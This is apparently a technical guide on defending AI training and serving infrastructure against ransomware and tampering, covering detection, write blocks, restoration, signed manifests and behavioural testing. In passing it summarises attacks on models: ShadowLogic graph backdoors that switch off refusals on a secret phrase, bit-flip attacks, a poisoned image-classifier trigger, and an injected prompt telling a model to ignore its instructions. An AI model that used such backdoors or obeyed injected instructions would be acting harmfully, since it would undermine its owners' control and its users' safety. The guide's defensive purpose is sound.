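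Behavioural monitoring is more useful against slow tampering, where an intruder changes the training data, the filters or the next version of the model but leaves every file readable. For example, suppose an intruder weakens a filter so that it blocks 1% of requests instead of the usual 2%. Over 1,000 requests, the number blocked would fall from about 20 to 10, which could still be chance because random variation has a standard deviation of about 4.4. Over 10,000 requests, the number would fall from about 200 to 100, a drop of about seven standard deviations, which chance could not plausibly explain. A busy service could collect that many requests within hours.

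Users might also have started asking different questions, which would change the rate without any tampering. Sending the same test inputs to the model every hour avoids this problem. The answers should barely change if the software, settings and random seed stay the same. A weakened filter would let through a request that it used to block. Hourly tests would still miss a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger, unless a test input happened to contain that trigger.

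## How do write suspension and isolation limit the damage?

Write suspension protects files that ransomware hasn't reached yet, and isolation keeps the attacker from reaching other systems. Neither repairs a file that is already encrypted. Both have to start automatically, because ransomware can ruin a checkpoint before anyone reads the alert. They are most reliable when the storage system enforces them, since an intruder who controls a machine can disable any protections that run on it.

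### The race against encryption

At 2 GB per second, twice the speed assumed so far, encrypting all 980 GB of the running example's checkpoint takes 490 seconds. Encrypting 1% of it, or 9.8 GB, takes about 5 seconds.

Five seconds is a minimum because disks commonly write in pages of 4,096 bytes, so changing 64 bytes means rewriting a whole page. Black Basta's pattern for large files encrypts 64 bytes in every 6,400, which touches about 4,096/6,400 = 64% of the pages. The disk then has to rewrite 627 GB, which takes about 314 seconds. An attacker who encrypts one continuous 1% of the file avoids this delay.

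Published encryption speeds vary widely. In 2022 the software company Splunk timed ten ransomware strains on nearly 100,000 files totaling 53.93 GB. *Ransomware Encrypts Nearly 100,000 Files in Under 45 Minutes* gives a median of 42 minutes and 52 seconds, or about 0.02 GB per second. Model files are much larger than those test files, so ransomware would spend a smaller share of its time opening and closing them. The 60 training machines in Lablup's study together wrote checkpoints at about 40 GB per second, so an attacker who controlled all of them might encrypt 980 GB in 25 seconds. A speed of 2 GB per second is a reasonable assumption for an attacker on one machine.

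The time ransomware takes to damage a checkpoint can depend more on the number of files than on their size. Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds and 42 Minutes* reports that LockBit took a median of 5 minutes and 50 seconds to encrypt the test files, or about 280 files per second. LockBit encrypts only the start of each file, so at that rate it would damage all 64 parts of a checkpoint in less than a quarter of a second, too quickly for any alarm to save the checkpoint.

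People respond to intrusions much more slowly than automated systems do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports average containment times of four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours without automation. The figures come from ReliaQuest, a security company that promotes automated response.

| Response | Time | Data encrypted by then at 2 GB/s |
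|---|---|---|
| Alert from the disk-level detector that Reategui and colleagues tested | Up to 5.2 seconds | 10.4 GB, about 1% of a checkpoint |
| Automated containment | 4 minutes | 480 GB, about half a checkpoint |
| Manual containment | 16 hours | 115 TB, or 117 checkpoints |

The storage system should stop writes within seconds, because even four minutes is too slow for this first step. The rest of the containment can follow in the next few minutes.

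### Ways to stop writes

The simplest method is to make the file system read-only, so that the operating system refuses every change. This stops ransomware that runs under an ordinary account, but an intruder with administrator rights can turn writing back on or write directly to the disk. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who gain these rights by installing a legitimate but flawed driver and can then also disable security monitors.

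A block in the storage system avoids this weakness because the storage server refuses changes to certain files, or all writes from a suspect machine, regardless of what that machine's operating system does. Only a storage administrator can lift the block. The detector design by Reategui and colleagues also depends on a trusted storage administrator who doesn't work from the machine under attack.

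Revoking credentials works well against someone changing cloud files with a stolen key, but it doesn't protect files on a machine's own disk, and a session that is already open may continue until it expires. The attacker may also have other accounts. Mandiant saw ransomware groups exploit badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that still work after passwords are changed.

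A snapshot preserves files as they were at one moment, but it doesn't stop further writes. AWS re:Post's *How to enable and configure Autonomous Ransomware Protection* describes a feature from the storage company NetApp that takes a snapshot and alerts administrators when file extensions, disk activity or entropy look suspicious. That snapshot includes any damage done before the alert, so the owner needs earlier snapshots too. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) pairs its detector with a script that copies recently changed files every minute. At 2 GB per second, the script could copy only 120 GB in a minute, so this method suits office documents better than checkpoints.

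Snapshots can also expire too soon. According to NetApp, the newest version of its software keeps an alert snapshot for seven hours by default, and for seven days if an administrator confirms the attack. Investigating and recovering from an attack can take longer than that, so the owner should lock the snapshot for longer. In its *Ransomware Recovery Guarantee* (2023), NetApp promises that not even a storage administrator can delete a locked snapshot before the lock expires.

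Copy-on-write puts each changed block in a new place and keeps the old one until the system classifies the change as safe. Work can continue in the meantime because the system doesn't block writes. ShieldFS, a Windows file system, uses this method to restore encrypted files when it detects malicious activity. The method needs spare space, 627 GB for the Black Basta pattern above, and an attacker might fill the disk to force out the old versions. Deleting an old checkpoint also frees no space until the waiting period ends. For a run that saves and deletes 12 checkpoints a day, each day of the waiting period takes up another 11.8 TB.

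| Method | Who can undo it | Does it survive an attacker with administrator rights on the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file system | The machine's administrator | No |
| Block in the storage system | A storage administrator | Yes |
| Revoked credentials | An administrator of the login system | Yes, unless the attacker has another credential or an open session |
| Automatic snapshot | A storage administrator, unless it is locked | Yes, if the storage system takes and keeps it |
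| Copy-on-write | Whoever controls how long old versions last | Yes in separate storage, but not in the host's own operating system |

Write suspension and isolation depend on the attacker not also having the storage administrator's password. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a group that has shifted from running ransomware on victims' machines to attacking through their cloud accounts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the group deletes snapshots and backups and tries to remove the locks on whatever remains. If it can't delete a file, it encrypts it with a new cloud key, then deletes the key.

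NetApp recommends requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive changes. That is a good rule for lifting a write block or deleting a snapshot, but imposing a block should need no approval because a delay would help only the attacker.

### How much to isolate

The narrowest form of isolation is to pause a single process. Pausing is better than killing it because it preserves the process's memory, which may still contain the key used to encrypt the files. But an intruder who controls the machine can start another process, and ENCFORGE can resume an interrupted encryption. Pausing a container might also fail if the attacker has already left it. JADEPUFFER's agent, for example, escaped from Langflow's container before launching the encryption.

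Pausing a virtual machine from outside stops everything on it and preserves its memory. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the virtualization system. Mandiant has seen groups encrypt the storage under many virtual machines at once from there. If a physical machine is disconnected from the network, ransomware can still keep encrypting its local disks.

Which network connection to cut depends on what the owner wants to keep running. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for computing, storage and management. On a cluster like this, the owner could cut a machine off from storage while its processors kept exchanging training data with other machines.

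Isolating a machine also means revoking all credentials stored on it. The attacker may have copied them, as JADEPUFFER's agent did, and may already be using them elsewhere.

Finally, the owner can quarantine a model file so that no server loads it and no backup job copies it over a good version. Min and Kwak's Algorithm 2 isolates only the affected model's files and suspends writes to them. It doesn't stop the ransomware from moving on to the next model, and, as published, it stops monitoring as soon as it raises an alert. The owner also needs to isolate the machine or the attacker's credentials.

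Isolating too many machines at first is usually better than searching for the exact source. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for hardware faults. When one run hung, the system removed six machines at once and replaced them with standby machines. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had faulty processors. The approach relies on machines failing independently, which they don't do in an attack. Standby machines with the same passwords and software flaws could be attacked next, so they need new credentials and patches before they join the run.

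### An order of action that keeps the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies, including copies of model weights, before containing an incident. Taken literally, this is dangerous during a ransomware attack, because copying the checkpoint takes as long as encrypting it. A snapshot resolves the conflict because it preserves the files within moments. A sensible order is:

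1. Block writes in the storage system, and take and lock a snapshot.
2. Stop all automatic deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping only the last three checkpoints. With those settings, three damaged saves could replace every good checkpoint within half an hour.
3. Disconnect the suspect machines but leave them switched on, and pause any that are virtual.
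4. Revoke their credentials from a clean machine.
5. Copy the machines' memory, then their disks and logs, and record who did what and when.
6. Check the model files, release those that pass and keep the rest in quarantine.

Responders should talk over a channel that doesn't depend on the company's accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* reports that Storm-0501 sent its ransom demand through Microsoft Teams from a compromised user's account. An intruder with that access might also read the response team's messages.

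The coalition's framework makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and has them consult the legal team first. That process is too slow for blocking writes, so the commander should approve automatic write blocks in advance.

### What can keep running

A server that already holds trusted weights in memory can usually keep answering users, because it doesn't need to write to the model files. It needs somewhere else to store its logs. The owner should stop the server from automatically restarting or launching extra copies, since either would load weights from the disk, and those weights may be damaged.

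Keeping a model online is riskier if the attacker may have altered it. Min and Kwak suggest restricting a restored model while it is still being tested, for example by blocking its calls to outside services, its writes to databases and its automated decisions. The same restrictions would make sense for a possibly altered model, but a model that might give harmful answers should go offline.

Training is harder to protect with a write block because it has to save checkpoints. Wan and colleagues warn that storage failures can make a run hang or crash. In their three months of records, full disks, failed connections to file systems and errors in one storage service account for about 9% of training incidents. A write block could have the same effect if the training software isn't designed to handle it. Software that saves checkpoints in the background can keep training and retry the save later.

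The risk in continuing is that a machine fails before the delayed save finishes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a rule of thumb of one failure every 4 to 8 hours on 512 processors, but Lablup measured one every 56.2 hours on 504. *SPARe* (2026) reports that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of processors. Wan and colleagues cite a failure every 2.78 hours on Meta's 16,000 processors, which scales to about 87 hours on 512, so Lablup's figure seems more realistic for a large training run. At Lablup's rate, a run on 2,048 processors would fail about every 13.8 hours.

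A crash costs much more than a delay. If the running example saves every two hours and crashes when the storage refuses a save, it loses two hours of work. Reloading takes another 33 minutes, going by Lablup's average. More frequent saves would reduce the loss, and *SPARe* gives a formula for the interval that keeps a run available for the largest share of the time:

$$T_c = T_s + \sqrt{T_s^2 + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)}$$

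If a save takes 25 seconds (*T*ₛ), failures are 13.8 hours apart (*T*_f) and a restart takes 33 minutes (*T*ᵣ), the best interval between saves is about 27 minutes. Saving that often would cut the time lost to a crash from about two and a half hours to one, but each extra save could trigger another false alarm.

A training run can also keep recent checkpoints outside the main storage. *TierCheck* stores small updates in the memory of the training machines and their neighbours, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. ByteDance's system saves checkpoints to memory and local disks after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. These copies protect the run against hardware failures while the main storage is blocked, but not against an intruder who controls the training machines and can erase the copies.

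### When to suspend writes automatically

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. Pausing costs *C* whether or not the attack is real, and prevents a loss *L* if it is. Not pausing therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so the system should pause when

$$p \times L > C$$

The run in the earlier example used 2,048 processors at $3 an hour each. If the owner has daily protected copies, a successful pause saves the two-hourly checkpoints made since the last copy, which hold an average of 11 hours of work worth about $67,600. If the owner has no protected copy and the run is 30 days old, the pause could save all 720 hours of work, worth $4.4 million.

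The probability *p* depends mostly on how often false alarms occur. If there is one real attack every ten years and a false alarm every five days (the lower of the two rates estimated earlier for checkpoint saves), there are about 730 false alarms per attack, so *p* is about 0.14%. At the higher rate, where every save triggers a false alarm, *p* is about 0.002%.

These false alarms happen during saves, so a ten-minute pause always interrupts a save. If the run keeps training, there is a 1.2% chance that a machine fails in those ten minutes and the run loses two extra hours of work, worth $12,288. The average loss is about $148 per pause. The table adds $50 for someone to examine each alert.

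| What the run does during the pause | Cost of the pause | Minimum *p*, with daily protected copies | Minimum *p*, with no protected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps training and saves ten minutes late | About $200 | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| Stands idle for ten minutes | About $1,070 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Crashes and restarts from the last checkpoint | About $15,700 | 23% | 0.4% |

If there is no protected copy, an alert with a 0.14% chance of being real justifies a pause unless the pause would crash the run. With daily protected copies, stopping all writes does more harm than it prevents in every case. If the detector raises an alarm at every save, an automatic pause is never worthwhile, and the owner needs to fix the detector first.

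A cheaper first response is for the storage system to take a snapshot and block changes to finished checkpoints while still accepting new files. Normal saves continue, so this costs little more than the $50 for examining the alert. With daily protected copies, it is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.07%, so it is justified for the 0.14% alert. Blocking changes to finished checkpoints all the time would be better still.

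A second warning sign can then justify stopping all writes. Suppose a decoy file changes in 80% of real attacks but in only one of every 1,000 false alarms. Both signs would then appear together in 80 real attacks for every 73 false alarms. Seeing both raises the probability of an attack to about 52%, which is high enough to stop all writes even if the run crashes.

Min and Kwak also prefer to raise the alert level in stages instead of shutting down at once. But ransomware can keep encrypting unprotected files at 2 GB per second while the system waits for more evidence. An immediate stop is better when there is no protected copy or when a single sign is strong, such as a request from Langflow to Docker for access to the whole machine. Waiting for a person to decide is rarely safe. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to another fell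 from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

An intruder could also set off false alarms to keep a run from saving. Operators should therefore isolate a machine that repeatedly causes alarms instead of pausing writes each time.

For a small job on eight processors, the 11 hours of work are worth only $264, so even a $50 check pays for itself only if *p* is above 19%. The owner should keep finished checkpoints permanently write-protected and use automatic pauses only for the strongest warning signs.

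## Which copy can be restored, and what do hashes and signatures prove?

The safest copy to restore is usually the newest one that was made before the intruder arrived or that matches a record from before then. Hashes (also called digests) and signatures help the owner find that copy. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash or signed it, and the model may already have been bad by then.

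### Dating the intrusion

*Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to recovering from ransomware, says an organization should be able to identify the right backup version, when each alteration happened and any other events around that time. This requires logs that the intruder couldn't edit.

Those logs often don't go back far enough. Sophos's Active Adversary Report (2026), which covers 661 incidents, found that cases of logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. Mandiant warns that even 90 days can be too short, because one kind of spying malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

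Sophos puts the median time before detection at three days, compared with Mandiant's 14. The shorter figure may be more accurate for ransomware, since espionage cases lengthened Mandiant's, but a median can't show when a particular break-in happened. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a median of about nine days for organizations that noticed the intruder themselves and 25 days for those that heard from someone else. Half of the second group took longer than 25 days, so a store that keeps checkpoints for 30 days might have few or none from before the break-in.

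The attack that encrypts the files may follow an earlier compromise. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, they used an earlier compromise. JADEPUFFER broke into the same Langflow server twice, so a checkpoint saved between the two break-ins would predate ENCFORGE but come after the intruder first got in.

### Why the newest intact checkpoint may be the wrong choice

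Suppose ransomware encrypts the running example's live files at noon on June 30, and the earliest sign of the intruder is a strange login just after noon on June 16. The owner has four copies to consider.

| Copy | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from 10 a.m. on June 30 | Matches the digest recorded that morning | Hold back, because the intruder could have interfered before the save |
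| Checkpoint from noon on June 16 | Matches the digest recorded at noon on June 16 | Resume training from here, unless older signs turn up |
| Released model, copied on June 28 | Matches a digest locked away on May 1 | Use it, because the bytes are the same as on May 1 |
| Public base model, downloaded on June 29 | Matches the publisher's signature | Use it, if the owner trusts the publisher |

A finished model is easier to verify because its digest may have been recorded before the intrusion, even if the copy was made afterwards. A checkpoint from a run in progress has no earlier digest to compare it with.

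Going back 14 days discards 336 hours of training, worth about $2.1 million on 2,048 processors at $3 an hour each. The owner may be able to save some of this by working out when the intruder could first have changed the checkpoints, the training data or the training code. If reliable logs show that the intruder was confined to a web server until noon on June 28, the checkpoint from that time is a reasonable choice, and the loss falls to about $295,000.

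Without such logs, the owner can still check the later checkpoints to some extent. The code and any training data that doesn't change during the run should match digests from before June 16. Matching digests wouldn't rule out direct changes to the weights. To look for those, the owner could repeat one day of training from a saved checkpoint and compare the result with the next day's checkpoint. This costs about $147,000, and if an intruder changed the weights on only one of the 14 days, it has a 1 in 14 chance of covering that day. Repeating all 14 days would cost as much as going back. Large training runs often can't be repeated exactly, so a small difference wouldn't prove tampering.

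If the intruder only encrypted files, the June 30 checkpoint is fine and going back to an earlier one wastes $2.1 million. The owner can quarantine the June 30 checkpoint and test its behaviour before deciding, but tests can miss a hidden trigger.

### Restoring in order

The owner has to restore the machine first, because an intruder who still controls it can alter whatever the owner loads next. Rebuilding it is safer than cleaning it. Mandiant describes malware on network devices that routinely survives clean-up and reboots, so the rebuild may have to include routers and VPN equipment. The owner also has to fix the flaw that let the intruder in before reconnecting anything.

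The owner should then create new credentials on the rebuilt machine so that the intruder can't capture them. The owner should secure the login system before changing individual passwords, because changing passwords doesn't remove an administrator account that the intruder created. In some cases that Help Net Security describes, attackers took dozens of powerful credentials from a company's password vault and then changed the passwords on privileged accounts to lock the defenders out. The new credentials therefore can't come from a vault that the intruder has opened.

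The owner can then restore the model files, checking each one before any program loads it, because loading a pickle file can run hidden code. An old checkpoint that exists only as a pickle file is best kept on a machine with no network access until the owner has converted it to another format.

Checking a file's hash adds little time if it happens during the copying. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed downloads of 140 GB, the size of the running example's weights. A plain download took 37 minutes, and calculating the SHA-256 digest along the way added less than 0.1%. Calculating it afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the whole file had to be read again. At the same speeds, a 980 GB checkpoint would take 4.3 hours if the digest were calculated during the download and 6.6 hours if it were calculated afterwards.

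The faster method leaves a gap, because someone could change the file after the check but before the model server reads it. Kliukovkin reduces this risk by giving the server read-only access, but other programs on the machine may still be able to write to the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises verifying a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

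After restoring the weights and tokenizer, the team restores the optimizer state and data position if training will continue, and then the code. The safety filters must be in place before the model answers any user. The vector index comes last because it must match both the restored documents and the restored model.

### What a training run needs in order to resume

The optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint, but a run also needs several small items that are easy to lose. One is its position in the training data. Suppose a run is meant to read 15 trillion tokens and stops after 6 trillion. If it resumes with the right weights but starts the data from the beginning, it will read the first 6 trillion tokens twice and never reach the last 6 trillion.

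It also needs the step number, because training usually makes smaller adjustments toward the end. Restarting this schedule would make the adjustments too large and could undo some of the run's progress. The state of the random number generator and the order in which the run shuffled its data matter too, since a saved position in the data is of little use if the order has changed.

All 64 parts of the checkpoint have to come from the same step. A mix of parts from 10 a.m. and noon might load without an error, because every part has the right size and format. Checking each part against its own digest wouldn't reveal the mistake either if they all matched.

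### What a signed manifest adds

A manifest lists all the files that belong together, with a digest for each. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The owner signs the list and keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change. To verify the model, a program checks the signature, recalculates every digest and compares the results with the list. If any digest doesn't match, the model is rejected. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue this way since March 2025.

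INTELLECT-2's simpler check compares each assembled checkpoint with a single reference digest. The digest travels through the same relay servers as the checkpoint, so an intruder who controlled a relay could replace both. A signature from the training computers would prevent this. After a mismatch, an INTELLECT-2 worker skips to the next checkpoint, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. After a ransomware attack there is no next checkpoint, so the owner has to try another copy of the same checkpoint and then an older checkpoint.

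Signatures are especially useful for offline backups because they remain valid wherever the file goes. Kalu and Davis argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) that a model hub's own security gives little assurance once a file has passed through a mirror, a company proxy or a transfer to an offline machine.

The different checks support different conclusions.

| Check | What a match shows | What it can miss |
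|---|---|---|
| Digest stored beside the file | The file and the digest agree | An intruder who replaced both |
| Digest in locked storage | The bytes equal those recorded on that date | Any alteration before that date |
| Signed manifest | Someone with the signing key approved exactly these files | A stolen key, or an older model with a valid signature |

None of these checks shows that the model is accurate or free of backdoors. CoSAI says signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. If the two manifests list different digests for the same file, the file changed between the two signings.

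An older model with a valid signature is especially dangerous during recovery, when people expect to see old files. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute a version that the owner had withdrawn because of a known weakness. Kliukovkin therefore recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. Recording the exact digest of the chosen copy and accepting only files that match it is safer still. A missing signature should also stop the restoration, because an attacker can delete signatures.

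Stolen keys are harder to deal with because an intruder can use them to sign an altered model. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can still sign files. But the log is outside the owner's network, so an entry from before the break-in is good evidence that the digest already existed then.

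### Lineage records

A lineage record connects a model to the data, code and earlier models that went into it. If an intruder altered a dataset on June 16, the owner can use these records to find every model trained on the altered version, along with any adapters built on those models. *Sentry* (2025) calls for integrity checks at every step of the pipeline, from the dataset to the deployed model. A signed lineage record can still be wrong or incomplete, because it is only the signer's account of what happened.

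The record linking a model file to its source is often incomplete after someone compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, which usually hold such compressed models. None recorded the software environment that produced the files, so nobody could expect to reproduce them byte for byte from the published information. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files tested using the published details alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly.

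An owner who restores the full-precision weights and compresses them again may therefore get a different digest even if nobody has tampered with them. Liu and Tsai also found that an attacker could hide small random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights among these harmless differences. The simplest solution is to back up and sign the compressed file itself, so that nobody has to recreate it. If someone else made the compressed file, the owner needs more than the maker's signature, which shows where the file came from but not that the maker converted the original faithfully.

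### Covering the computation graph

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. Some formats, such as ONNX, also store a computation graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the graph without changing the trained weights. The added operations turned off a model's refusals when the prompt contained a secret phrase. On a set of harmful requests that the original models had always refused, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with Phi-3 mini and 70% with Llama 3.2 3B. Responses took 1.2% longer, and answers to ordinary prompts looked the same.

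Schulz and colleagues call traditional model checksums ineffective against this attack, which is true of a checksum that covers only the weights. But the attack would change a SHA-256 digest of the file containing the graph. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, so an owner might check that file and overlook the much smaller one with the graph. The researchers recommend signing the full graph and automatically comparing each deployed graph with a stored version. Both methods work only if the owner recorded the graph before the attacker changed it.

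A safetensors file contains no computation graph, so the code and configuration determine the calculation, and the manifest has to include them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that people often sign only the weights or the packaged software, then keep editing templates and configuration files. Signing everything and verifying it when the model runs would have blocked the paper's attack.

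### Checking weights in memory

A file check doesn't protect weights already loaded into a server's memory. Attackers can sometimes flip individual bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, and a few well-chosen flips can ruin a model. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier from about 70% to 0.18% with ten flips.

RADAR divides the weights into groups and calculates a two-bit checksum for each group as the model runs. It compares each checksum with a reference in secure memory on the chip, and sets the whole group to zero if the two differ. Two bits are usually enough because the attack mostly flips the most significant bit of a weight. The system detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips, added less than 1% to the running time, and brought accuracy back to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size.

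Li and colleagues tested only two small image models with 8-bit weights. The references for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 KB. An 8-bit version of the running example would need about 34 MB with groups of 512 weights, which is much harder to fit in secure on-chip memory.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a later paper, examines protecting only the most sensitive weights in models that control robots. It estimates that one parity byte (a simple error check) for every eight bytes of data would add about 0.9 GB to an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters. Protecting 3.1% to 5.3% of the weights made the attack harder on some designs. On another design, protecting 14% of the weights in the part that produces the robot's movements failed because the attack flipped bits in unprotected weights instead. However, that design already took about 30 times as many flips to break.

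For recovery from ransomware, these checks matter less than verifying the files. An owner who suspects that the weights in memory have changed can reload them from a verified copy if the machine is clean.

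## How can a restored model be shown to behave as it did before?

If every file of a restored model matches its digest from before the attack, and the software and settings are unchanged, the model will behave as it did before. A behavioural test matters most when the owner has no such digest, or has had to retrain the model, compress it again or move it to different software. The test can reveal widespread damage with very few inputs, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor whose trigger was not among them.

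### How BIPS decides

Min and Kwak place BIPS, the Behavior-Aware Integrity Protection System, between restoring a model and putting it back into service. BIPS doesn't look for ransomware or repair anything. Its main procedure, Algorithm 1, has six steps:

1. Load the restored model, and block it if it doesn't load.
2. Run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its outputs can't reach users or other systems.
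3. Give it the golden dataset and record its answers and their probabilities.
4. Calculate its accuracy, and block it if the accuracy is below a set minimum.
5. Calculate the KL divergence between the baseline probabilities and the new ones, and block it if the divergence is above a set maximum.
6. Otherwise, approve it.

If BIPS blocks the model, people decide whether to retrain it, go back to an older version or offer a limited service. Min and Kwak give no values for the two limits in Algorithm 1. In their experiments, each decision is based on a single measure, and only one experiment uses KL divergence.

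They suggest a golden dataset of at most a few thousand inputs, with 10 to 50 for each class a classifier can choose. A language model doesn't have these classes, so the owner has to decide what to cover. A sensible set would include ordinary requests, requests the model should refuse, every language and tool the service supports, and inputs that previously caused trouble.

### Three ways to measure a change

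In the earlier loan example, the model's probability of "approve" fell from 90% to 60%, a KL divergence of 0.33 bits. KL divergence can also be infinite. An infinite result is a good reason to block a model, but it doesn't measure how bad the damage is, and a single one makes the average over the golden dataset infinite.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids this by comparing each set of probabilities with the average of the two:

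$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

For the loan model, the average *M* is 75% "approve" and 25% "refuse". The original is 0.105 bits from the average and the restored model is 0.078 bits from it, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.09 bits. The divergence stays the same if the two models are swapped, and its maximum is 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

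**Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th token of a text with *N* tokens, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better.

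### The four experiments

Min and Kwak tested BIPS on four models.

| Model | Test inputs | What they changed | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 32 images | Random noise in about 30% of the weights | Infinite KL divergence | Block |
| ResNet-18 | The same 32 images | A setting that favours one class | KL divergence of 15.19 | Block |
| TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters | 5 prompts | Random noise in 0.1% of the weights | Perplexity rose from 33 to 7.5 million | Block |
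| Mistral-7B, a language model | 20 prompts | Text added to each prompt, telling the model to ignore its instructions | Correct refusals rose from 50% to 87.5%, and answers to benign requests fell from 100% to 0% | Approve |
| A small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset | 150 ordinary images, plus images with a trigger | Poisoned training data that created a backdoor | Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.024 on ordinary images and 0.627 on triggered ones | Flagged 0.67% of ordinary images and 100% of triggered ones |

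#### Damaged weights

The damaged ResNet-18 and TinyLlama models still loaded, so they would have passed a recovery procedure that checks only whether a model loads, such as the one Min and Kwak use for comparison. Min and Kwak also list checksum validation among the conventional checks that aren't enough, but neither experiment shows a checksum failing to detect damage. Comparing the files with a digest recorded before the attack would have revealed all of this damage without running the model.

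The damage was also obvious enough that almost any test would have caught it. TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity was 7.5 million, far worse than guessing.

Real ciphertext could be even more obvious than the noise in this experiment, because one in every 256 possible BF16 values is either infinity or NaN (not a number). If TinyLlama's weights were stored in BF16 and ransomware encrypted 0.1% of them, about 4,300 of the 1.1 million affected weights would be infinite or NaN, and the owner could find them by searching the file.

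The TinyLlama test would be much less useful for detecting subtle changes. Min and Kwak block the model only if its perplexity more than doubles, so a model that scored 60 instead of 33 would pass. The five prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and they don't list the expected endings. The test therefore seems to measure how well the model predicts the words of the prompt, so a model that now named the wrong capital might still pass.

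#### A model that refused everything

The Mistral-7B experiment tested whether hostile instructions in the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The 20 prompts included benign requests, requests the model should refuse, such as those for personal data, and borderline requests for emotional support or advice. With the hostile text added, the model refused every benign request.

The gate approved it anyway, because the decision depended only on how often the model refused requests it should refuse. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score. Without the hostile text, the model had refused half of the requests it should refuse. Min and Kwak allowed a drop of 0.1, so the passing score was 0.40, and the model scored 0.875.

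No one had altered the model's weights in this experiment, so approving the model file was reasonable, but the test still exposed a serious flaw in the gate. A restored model with a damaged safety filter or the wrong standing instructions could behave the same way. Min and Kwak conclude that BIPS should check service quality as well as refusals. The obvious fix is to block a model if either score falls too far.

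The scores are also based on very few prompts. Since 0.875 is seven-eighths, there were probably eight prompts that the model should have refused, and the score rose because it refused seven of them instead of four. One changed answer would then move the score by 0.125, which is more than the allowed drop.

#### The backdoored image classifier

The CIFAR-10 experiment is the only one with a hidden backdoor. Min and Kwak put a small red square in the corner of some training images of cars and labelled them as birds. The resulting model classified 67% of ordinary test images correctly, but misclassified every car with a red square as a bird. They compared its output probabilities with those of a model trained on clean data, and flagged any image where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two exceeded a threshold.

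The 100% detection rate comes from images Min and Kwak made with the trigger they planted. An owner restoring a model after an attack doesn't know the trigger, and if they did, they could test for it directly. The result shows that the backdoor causes a large change when active, but not that BIPS can find the backdoor.

The threshold is a problem too. Min and Kwak set it at the mean plus three standard deviations of the divergence on ordinary images:

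$$\theta = 0.0240 + 3 \times 0.0253 = 0.0998$$

These numbers come from the backdoored model itself. Algorithm 3, the version of the gate for this experiment, approves a model if its average divergence over the golden dataset is no higher than the threshold. The backdoored model's average on the ordinary images is 0.0240, and the threshold is that same average plus three standard deviations, so Algorithm 3 is bound to approve the model.

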